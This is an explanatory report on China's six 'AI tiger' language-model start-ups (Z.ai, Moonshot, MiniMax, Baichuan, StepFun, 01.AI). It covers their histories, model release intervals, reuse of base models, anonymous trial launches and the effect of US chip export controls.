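# China's "AI tiger" companies and their competition with US AI developers

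## The six companies and what became of them

The AI tigers are six Chinese start-ups that made their names by building large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are Z.ai (known abroad as Zhipu AI until July 2025), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Chinese investors and journalists began to group them together in 2024, when each looked like a possible competitor to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models.

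By late 2026 the six companies were no longer all in the same business. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were releasing new models every two or three months, mostly free to download, and selling access to them for much less than OpenAI and Anthropic charge. StepFun was also still training models, but it intended them for phones and cars. Baichuan had turned to medicine, and 01.AI to software and advice for executives.

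### Basic terms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The first training run is long, uses an enormous amount of text, and produces the base model. Post-training is shorter and can be repeated. It turns the base model into a useful assistant or an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks with software tools. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the summer of 2026, share the same base model but differ in post-training.

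A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them, even if the licence limits commercial use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 qualifies, although large hosting companies have to share revenue with Moonshot. In a staged release, a company first offers the model only to some users or only through its own servers, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.1, which went to subscribers in late March 2026 and became downloadable on 7 April. The release interval is the number of days between one company's successive main models. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, an interval of 59 days.

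Companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens, which are units of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company might collect a million of Claude's answers to programming questions and train its own model to answer the same way.

The frontier is the set of most capable publicly released models at a given date. In July 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability gap is the number of months between a US model reaching a score and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. If a US model scored 70% on a test in January and a Chinese model released in July scores 70%, the gap on that test is six months.

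Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others are external, such as a filter on the company's servers that catches the question, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines can avoid the external safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that test models. CAISI examined the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

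### From a hundred models to six tigers

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, China had hundreds of language models. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, put the number at 238 in October 2023, up from 79 in June, according to the South China Morning Post. TechNode (2025), a news site on Chinese technology, put it above 300 by the end of 2023. Far fewer had permission to serve the public. The government did not approve the first batch of eight until August 2023. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, published by the Berlin think tank MERICS, later counted 117 approved models.

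People called this the "war of a hundred models". The Japan Times (2023) credited the phrase to a senior Tencent executive speaking that September, but it had already appeared in a headline of 17 August 2023, archived on *百川智能*, the page about Baichuan on the Chinese technology site DoNews. In Chinese the words echo the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a Communist campaign against the Japanese army in 1940, and according to the China Media Project the phrase became a common official buzzword. Li told a forum in Shenzhen that China needed a million applications, but "we don't need 100 big models" (South China Morning Post, 2023). Baidu had its own model to protect, but investors were also warning of a shakeout.

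Investors picked the tigers out of this crowd of start-ups and took most of 2024 to settle on six. In April, Jiang listed Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax in the South China Morning Post as "four new AI tigers". The name distinguished them from four older "AI dragons", including SenseTime and Megvii, which had built their businesses on image recognition. A month later, The Irish Times (2024) also listed four leaders, but with 01.AI in place of Baichuan. In December, ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, counted five tigers, leaving out StepFun. Liu (2025), a cover story in Caixin Weekly, lists all six and gives a valuation above $1 billion as the criterion for inclusion.

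The "tiger" label went to companies that had raised money at high valuations, and they did not have to pass a technical test to get it. DeepSeek, which soon overshadowed all six, was never a tiger because it grew out of a quantitative trading firm that paid for its research, so it took no part in the funding rounds that made the others famous. Quartz's *Meet the 'Six Tigers' that dominate China's AI industry* noted the omission in March 2025.

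### The companies

Z.ai is the oldest of the six. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (2025) counts it among the earliest Chinese companies in the field. Its first GLM model dates from 2022. Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi invested in 2023. Z.ai installs models on customers' own machines, which government bodies and large firms like, and also rents out access over the internet. Both businesses grew quickly in 2025, and total revenue rose from 312 million to 724 million yuan (about $106 million), according to *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (Lin, 2026). The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

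Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google Brain and Meta, founded Moonshot AI in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua. He named it after Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Alibaba led a $1 billion funding round in February 2024, and Tencent invested that August. Moonshot's first product, the chatbot Kimi, stood out in October 2023 because it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once. The company's main business is now its Kimi models, which developers use for programming and long office tasks.

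Yan Junjie and other computer vision researchers left SenseTime, one of the old dragons, to found MiniMax in December 2021. Its early money came from the games company miHoYo, and later from Alibaba and Tencent. It started in entertainment with Glow, an October 2022 app that let users make up characters and chat with them. Glow had nearly five million users within months, before it disappeared from Chinese app stores. Its successors are Talkie, for foreign markets, and Xingye, for China. MiniMax also makes the video generator Hailuo and a line of general text models. It listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai, and Lin gives its 2025 revenue as $79 million, more than double the year before.

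Wang Xiaochuan founded Baichuan in April 2023. Wang had previously built Sogou, a search engine that first gained users through its software for typing Chinese, and brought many former colleagues to Baichuan. The company released its first open-weight model by June 2023, and Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi invested within six months of its founding. Today Baichuan makes medical models and a family health assistant. Its latest model, M4, came first on three versions of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (可, 2026). The Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Beijing Children's Hospital are trying out specialist versions with patients, the business daily Yicai (第一财经) reported in *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026).

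Jiang Daxin, a former global vice-president at Microsoft, founded Shanghai-based StepFun in April 2023. Its backers include Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company. Its early work included the trillion-parameter model Step-2, launched in July 2024, and a role-playing app that it later stopped promoting. It has been strongest in speech, image and video models.

The best-known founder is Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China, then became a venture investor, and started 01.AI in 2023. Its first models were called Yi. According to *对话李开复* (宋, 2026), an interview with Lee, 01.AI raised less outside capital than the others. In the interview, Lee names Palantir, rather than OpenAI, as the company's example. Palantir is an American firm that combines data for governments and big companies and helps them act on it.

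### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek published V3, a general model, in the last week of December 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both were strong, cheap to use and open-weight. This was close to the worst thing that could happen to a start-up that had raised money to build the best Chinese model. In the TMTPost (钛媒体) article *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的*, a member of the pre-training team at a large Chinese technology company described the fear that a start-up might spend everything on catching up with GPT-4, only for OpenAI or one of the giants to give away an equally good model. DeepSeek gave the models away instead, with the same effect on the start-ups.

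Most of the six went quiet for half a year. KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring* describes reshuffles and departures, and cites data from the job site Maimai showing that about 41% of staff at the six companies had marked themselves as open to other offers by early July 2025. Moonshot had a large model planned for the middle of the year. The company rushed out a stopgap the same day R1 appeared, but it drew little praise.

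The recovery came that summer, when MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai all released new models within about two months. They had also adopted DeepSeek's practice of releasing open weights and detailed technical papers. KrASIA reports that this became standard after R1, whereas many Chinese developers had previously kept their weights closed and boasted about the number of parameters. Open weights make commercial sense because developers are the first people to try a model, and a free download is the quickest way to reach them.

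Baichuan and 01.AI did not come back. It is tempting to say that DeepSeek knocked them out, but the dates do not quite fit.

01.AI announced on 2 January 2025 that most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba, according to the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026). The announcement came 18 days before DeepSeek released R1 and a week after it released V3, but a deal of this kind surely takes longer than a week to arrange. Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) dates the change to mid-2024. Lee may have made the decision then, but 01.AI still released Yi-Lightning in October 2024, so January 2025 is the safer date for the end of large-scale training. In the interview with 宋, Lee explains the decision as a calculation of how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was.

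It is less clear whether the new business works. 01.AI had 250 million yuan of audited revenue in 2025 and, by May 2026, more than 1.5 billion yuan in orders. A sceptical essay from July 2026, 虎嗅网's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), points out that customers are buying largely because of Lee, who personally gets the company access to chief executives, and that its projects are still tailor-made and hard to repeat. Earlier that month, 01.AI had announced products meant to package its advice as software, including a "boss AI" that checks meeting notes, sales records and accounts for signs of trouble. According to 财经网's *李开复携“一号位 AI” 产品亮相，帮老板们做决策改善财报* (2026), 01.AI's own orders grew fivefold after it began using these tools, but the figure is internal, and Lee was travelling the world to sell at the time.

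Baichuan took longer to stop training general models. Caixin reported that it cut back on base models at the end of 2024, and a DoNews headline of 8 March 2025 said it had stopped training new general models. In April, Wang wrote to all staff that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine. Nearly all the co-founders objected, according to TMTPost (钛媒体), and Wang overruled them. One of them, Ru Liyun, had wanted to focus on programming, which became the first really large market for these models and the source of Z.ai's success. Ru was the last co-founder to leave, in 2026.

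Former employees quoted in the same article think Baichuan gave up a winning position. One recalls that its 2024 revenue was far above Zhipu's, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures. The article mentions only a little over 100 million yuan from selling model access, while Zhipu's revenue that year was 312 million yuan. Still, Baichuan had money, staff and customers when it stopped. DeepSeek probably confirmed a decision that Baichuan and 01.AI were already moving toward.

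### What StepFun does now

StepFun is still in the race, but it competes differently from Z.ai and Moonshot. It still trains general models, including Step 3.7 Flash (May 2026), which has open weights, and Step 5 Preview (September), which does not, but it plans to get its models into devices. By StepFun's own count, reported in 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), they run on more than 42 million phones and cars from partners such as OPPO, Honor and ZTE. The article's rationale for the plan is that a carmaker can't replace a model built into its dashboard as quickly as a developer who rents one over the internet can switch to a cheaper one.

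As its emphasis changed, StepFun also got a new chairman. Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii and chairman of a car technology company, took the post in January 2026, with charge of strategy and technical direction, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). In July StepFun showed its own phone, the StepX Neo, which it calls the world's first agentic smartphone, according to Chang's *China’s StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to ‘world’s first AI phone’* (2026). The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan. Between July and October, TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) carried an unconfirmed report that the phone business would move into a separate company, leaving the original one to make models. Revenue was still modest, at nearly 500 million yuan in 2025, with about 1.2 billion expected for 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元*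 (2026).

| Company | Founder and year | Still trains general base models? | Main business in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, 2019 | Yes | GLM models for programming, government and business |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 2023 | Yes | Kimi models and programming tools |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 2021 | Yes | Text and video models, character apps |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, 2023 | Yes | Models for phones and cars, its own phone |
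| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, 2023 | No, stopped by spring 2025 | Medical models and a health assistant |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, 2023 | No, moved most of the team to Alibaba in January 2025 | Software and advice for heads of companies and governments |

### The rivals at home

The tigers compete with other Chinese companies at least as much as with American ones, and most of these Chinese rivals are far richer than they are. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. Doubao had 172 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Caixin. Moonshot's Kimi fell from 36 million monthly users to under 10 million in the ten months to September 2025. ByteDance also planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan on AI equipment and services in 2026, according to a Reuters figure that Lin repeats. That is about 220 times what Z.ai earned in 2025.

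Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, competes with the tigers for developers through its Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. It is also their shareholder and supplier. According to MERICS, it has invested in at least five of the leading start-ups. It held 12.5% of MiniMax after the listing, and MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from it in the first nine months of 2025, equal to about 70% of MiniMax's full-year revenue. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also has stakes in several tigers and makes its own Hunyuan models. Meituan, an early backer of Z.ai, now publishes open-weight models too, under the name LongCat.

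DeepSeek is independent of the tigers and holds no shares in them. According to 节点财经, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen were the top three AI apps in China in March 2026, and no tiger could realistically outspend ByteDance or Alibaba on advertising to change that. That left small companies to sell to developers, mainly for programming. Many of those customers are abroad, where the tigers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

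## How often they release and how the pace is kept up

Since mid-2025, Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot and MiniMax have each released a new main model every ten to thirteen weeks on average. OpenAI and Anthropic have released theirs about as often. The Chinese companies keep up the pace largely by training a base model once and then releasing several improved versions of it. All three slowed down in the second half of 2026, when each had its longest gap yet between main models.

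### Which releases count

The interval between releases depends on what counts as a release. Z.ai's list of launches, *New Released*, has 16 entries from GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025 to GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026, or one every 26 days. But nine of the 16 are side products, such as an image generator, a speech recogniser, an agent that makes slides, and smaller versions of models Z.ai had already released.

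The table counts only the model that each company offered as its best general language model at the time. It leaves out vision models, programming-only models such as Moonshot's K2.7 Code, and the smaller, cheaper models that Z.ai and MiniMax call "Flash". The dates are launch dates, even where the company released the weights later.

| Company | Model | Launch | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
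| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | 52 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 54 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 59 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | 101 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 | 56 |
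| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 62 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 87 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 100 |
| MiniMax | M1 | June 2025 | – |
| MiniMax | M2 | October 2025 | about 4 months |
| MiniMax | M2.1 | December 2025 | about 2 months |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | February 2026 | under 2 months |
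| MiniMax | M2.7 | March 2026 | about 1 month |
| MiniMax | M3 | 1 June 2026 | about 2½ months |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December 2026 | 185 |

The Z.ai dates up to GLM-5.2 come from the company's list. The dates of K2 and its September update come from Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log*, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis takes the K2.5 date from Moonshot's blog. The American cloud company Cloudflare offered K2.6 on the day it came out, according to its *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026). The M4 date comes from 刘's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026).

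Two of the Z.ai dates are debatable. Subscribers had GLM-5.1 in late March, so the wait after GLM-5 was really about six weeks, and the wait for GLM-5.2 was correspondingly longer. The company also lists GLM-5.3 under 18 August, four days after the launch, when developers could first pay to use it through the API (the interface that connects their own programs to a model). Neither choice affects the average, which depends only on the first and last dates and the number of models in between.

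Z.ai released eight models in 483 days, an average of 69 days between releases. Moonshot released seven in 470 days, an average of 78 days, or 67 if K2.7 Code counts as a main model. MiniMax released seven in nearly 18 months, an average of about three months. That average falls to about two and a half months if M3.1 Flash, launched on 19 October 2026, is included. There is a fair case for including it, because MiniMax released no larger M3.1 alongside it.

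The averages don't show that releases have recently slowed. Moonshot's intervals have grown with every release, from 56 days to 100. Z.ai took 101 days to release GLM-5.4, though it had never before taken more than 83, and MiniMax went half a year without a new flagship. One long interval per company is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but none of the three still releases a new model every two months.

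### OpenAI and Anthropic over the same months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ten days after GLM-4.5 came out. It then released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6, not counting versions meant only for programming or quick chat. GPT-6 was out by 27 October 2026, because China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with it. That is seven models in at most 446 days, with an average of at most 74 days between releases.

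Anthropic's average gap between main models is nearly the same. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by the same cutoff date in October 2026, an average of at most 75 days between releases. Anthropic also sells a more capable line called Fable, and counting Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as main models lowers the average to 57 days or less.

These are upper limits, since the last model in each series may have come out some weeks before anyone compared it with K3.1 Pro. Even so, Z.ai's 69 days is hardly different from the American figures, and Moonshot and MiniMax are slower by the same measure. The Chinese companies probably seem faster because there are more of them. The three together released 22 main models between June 2025 and December 2026, about one every 25 days, excluding DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

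It is surprising that the AI tigers keep up with US developers, given how much smaller they are. They can do so partly because their new versions often reuse an existing base model.

### Using a base model again

The clearest case is GLM-5.3, which kept the base model of GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, "every gain comes from post-training". The base has 743 billion parameters, or 753 billion by the count on the download page. The page still refers readers to the February 2026 technical report on GLM-5.

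DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, describes the method in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai first needed many practice tasks, each in its own simulated workspace. In one, the model gets a machine learning engineer's computer, where a training program has slowed down. It has to find the cause, speed the program up and prove that the results are no worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces by hand, so they had AI agents build them, and sometimes the scoring too.

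A separate agent checked that each task had a solution and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or half-finished task. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Z.ai adjusted the model after single attempts. Companies normally wait for a whole batch, which wastes time when one attempt takes minutes and another takes hours.

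Z.ai did all this without repeating the long first training run, and the improvement was large for a 59-day period. On Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found a smaller gain on its composite index, from 53 to 60. I expect the company's own tests to favor its model, but the seven-point gain on the independent index is still a real improvement for a model with an old base.

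Companies repeat post-training so often because it takes much less computing power than pre-training. MiniMax used 20% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for M4's pre-training, and presents that as a large amount. At that ratio, a company could run five rounds of reinforcement learning with the computing power needed to pre-train one new base model, not counting experiments and testing.

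Running a model efficiently also matters, because reinforcement learning consists mostly of letting the model attempt tasks. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, told investors in August 2026 that with the same computing power, post-training can grow roughly in line with gains in running efficiency, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax最值钱的东西不在财报里*. A model that runs twice as efficiently can therefore attempt about twice as many tasks. MiniMax also moves chips to testing at night, when fewer customers are using them.

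Moonshot has also reused its base models, but with more training in between. K2.5 started from the base model of K2, which Moonshot had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2.6 and K2.7 Code have the same architecture as K2.5, which fits with further reuse but doesn't prove it.

K3.1 Pro started from K3. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) describes a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, with a version that uses fewer of those tokens and so needs less computation for long texts. K3.1 Pro took longer than any other Kimi model in the table, even though its base already existed.

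### New base models

Kimi K3 came out 370 days after K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and a new attention design. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency, which is roughly how much capability a model gains from a given amount of training.

K3 came out only 87 days after K2.6. Moonshot can hardly have designed, trained and tested a model of that size in under three months, so it must have been working on K3 while still releasing versions of K2. The time between releases is therefore a poor measure of how long a model takes to make. Moonshot's customers waited a year for a new base model, with new releases every two or three months in between.

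MiniMax's M4 is also new and very large, with 2.74 trillion parameters. It is probably the model that the company had previously called M3 Pro. In August MiniMax told investors to expect M3.1, an improved M3, and then M3 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters and a second version of its own attention design. No M3 Pro had appeared by 3 December, and M4 has that attention design and nearly that many parameters. Version numbers are a marketing decision, so the jump from 3 to 4 is not a measure of technical change.

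The 185-day gap before M4 may have been partly due to problems MiniMax had to fix. Yan admitted on the same call that the company had made errors of judgement and execution with M3 and that its systems for evaluating models were poor. MiniMax then rebuilt its research infrastructure.

GLM-5.4 is harder to classify. It is Z.ai's first "loop transformer", a design that runs a group of layers several times for each token. According to the company, quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), this makes the network deeper without adding parameters. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that a member of Z.ai's operations team said the company had spent the past three months scaling up both the model's size and the looping method. That is about the length of the gap after GLM-5.3. A bigger model with a new design suggests much more than another round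 of post-training.

### Launching before the weights are out

Z.ai gave GLM-5.4 to subscribers first, as it had with GLM-5.1. The model appeared on 23 November in the model menu of the company's subscription for programmers. When TechNode reported the launch, Z.ai had not yet published a full technical description, a parameter count or any benchmark results. Willison tried the model that day but had to buy a subscription because the ordinary API did not offer it.

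Moonshot and MiniMax also publish a model's weights after launching it, though they open the model to all paying developers at launch. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November, 12 days after launch. MiniMax published those of M3.1 Flash on 23 October, four days after launch, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports. Companies can also delay for other reasons, as when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for safety work.

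Launching a model to customers before releasing its weights brings the company revenue and feedback sooner and lets it control how many customers it starts with. It does little to speed up the pace of releases. If every model reaches customers ten days before its weights appear, every launch moves forward by ten days and the intervals between launches stay the same.

### Anonymous trials

On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared, without its maker's name, on OpenRouter, a website where developers can use models from many companies. According to TMTPost, it topped the site's popularity chart within days, and late on 26 August Z.ai revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax likewise released an early version of M3.1 Flash anonymously, under the name Space Bunny. Yicai's *MiniMax正式发布新一代Flash模型M3.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had processed more than 200 trillion tokens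 by the time MiniMax identified itself as the maker. This is about 13 times the amount of text that Moonshot used to train K2, although much of it was probably repetition, since programming agents send the same files many times.

A trial like this gives a company several things it would otherwise have to arrange separately. Thousands of strangers try the model on real tasks, which are messier than benchmark questions, and their traffic load-tests the servers. They also judge the model without knowing who made it. This is useful to a Chinese company that suspects foreign developers of rating its models lower because they are Chinese, or to any company that wants to know whether its last model succeeded because of the company's name. If the model disappoints, the company can withdraw it without embarrassment.

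The trial can also overlap with the final stage of development. MiniMax describes Space Bunny as an early version, so it evidently kept changing the model after outsiders had started using it. Ox Alpha ran for only six days before its unveiling, which left little time for retraining, so its trial looks more like a server test combined with publicity. Both were small models, however, and there is no sign that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself this way or that Moonshot did so with K3.

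### Rivals and holidays

The companies often launch models close to their competitors' release dates. Moonshot rushed out a model on the day DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In 2026, Moonshot launched K3 exactly a month after Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Z.ai followed 29 days later with GLM-5.3, which tied with K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. In October, DeepSeek updated its V4.1 Flash on the 17th, MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on the 19th and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on the 24th.

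When companies release models this frequently, their launches will often fall close together by chance. If five Chinese companies each released a model every 75 days and ignored one another's schedules, the chance that at least one of the other four would launch something within five days of any given release would be nearly one half. The October cluster could therefore easily be a coincidence. The January 2025 rush was not a coincidence, and a company with a nearly finished model has an obvious reason to release it before a rival's model makes it look outdated.

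Release dates line up more clearly with holidays, at least at Z.ai. GLM-4.6 came out on the eve of China's week-long National Day holiday, GLM-4.7 three days before Christmas, and GLM-5 five days before the Lunar New Year. A holiday gives a team a natural deadline and gives programmers time to try new tools. But Z.ai's four later models don't follow this pattern, so holidays can explain only a few days' difference in some release dates.

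### How long they wait after training

There is very little public evidence on how long the three companies wait between finishing training and releasing a model. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists the settings for more than a dozen tests, including the time limits, but not the date training ended. The public dates allow only rough bounds on the wait.

MiniMax provides the best evidence of how soon a model is released after training. On its results call in late August, the company described M3 Pro as still in development. If M3 Pro was released as M4 on 3 December, the gap between the end of training and launch was at most about three months, and probably much shorter, because some of the training must have taken place after the call. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about seven weeks for M3.1 Flash.

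If Z.ai began post-training GLM-5.3 only after launching GLM-5.2, post-training and testing together took at most 59 days. It may well have begun earlier, with a second team, in which case the work could have taken longer. The weeks between a model's launch and the publication of its weights don't show how long the work took either, since paying customers are already using the model by then.

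## Computing power under US export controls

The AI tigers need large numbers of specialised chips but can't freely buy the best ones. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Z.ai (Zhipu) has faced a further ban since January 2025. By late 2026 the Chinese government was also limiting imports of American chips. The companies compensate by making their models more efficient, renting chips and using Chinese-made ones, but in early 2026 Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax ran short of capacity to serve their customers.

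### Training and serving

Companies use chips both to train models and to run them for users, which the industry calls inference. A training run links thousands of chips for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them leave fast processors idle. Inference consists of smaller jobs that one or a few servers can handle, so a company can spread the work over several sites and several kinds of chip. The number of chips needed for inference depends on how many customers a company has and how much they use its models.

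As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H200 running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Two thousand H200s could have completed this training in about six weeks, not counting experiments and failed runs.

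By the same rule, serving K2 takes more computing power than training it did once customers have put about 47 trillion tokens through the model. MiniMax's Space Bunny processed more than 200 trillion tokens during its anonymous trial alone. Companies can store and reuse calculations for repeated text, so the trial used less computing power than the rule implies, but serving a popular model can still take far more than training it.

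### What the US forbids

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences, issued rules requiring a licence to sell China any chip above certain limits on calculating speed and on the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections, and a year later BIS extended the licence requirement to those. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than its best chips but has plenty of memory, so it is better suited to running AI models than to training them. The US required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

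For years the controls dealt mainly with where chips were shipped, so a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls.

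The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s in one data centre or several linked ones. A company with that many would need nearly four months to train a model like K2, so the limit allows enough computing power for experiments but hardly enough for a frontier model.

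Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had never enforced.

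### The H200

The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but no Chinese chip yet matches it for training. The US barred its sale to China until 2025, when President Trump said approved customers could buy it. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the US on their way from Taiwan, at a 25% tariff. Ten Chinese companies won approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

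Beijing then restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In early November, about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 altogether, and should use Chinese chips to run trained models where possible. This protects Chinese chipmakers' sales of chips for running models, the use for which their products are closest to good enough.

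On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the H200's generation) to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. She did not say why. American rules still allowed approved Chinese companies to buy H200s, but the Chinese government was letting few into the country.

High prices for advanced AI chips in China reflect strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but within US export limits. The cards' total list price is more than $35 billion, which is more than any of the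 AI tigers can afford.

### Z.ai on the Entity List

In January 2025 the US added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List, a register of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the US government accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, but gave no details. Anyone supplying them with an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses applications by default. The rules cover American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products with American content.

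Every Chinese company already needed a licence for the most advanced chips before Z.ai was added to the US Entity List. The listing extends that requirement to products that Moonshot and MiniMax can still buy without a licence, such as weaker graphics cards, and makes it very unlikely that Z.ai could become an approved buyer of the H200. It doesn't stop Z.ai from selling to Americans, or Americans from downloading its models.

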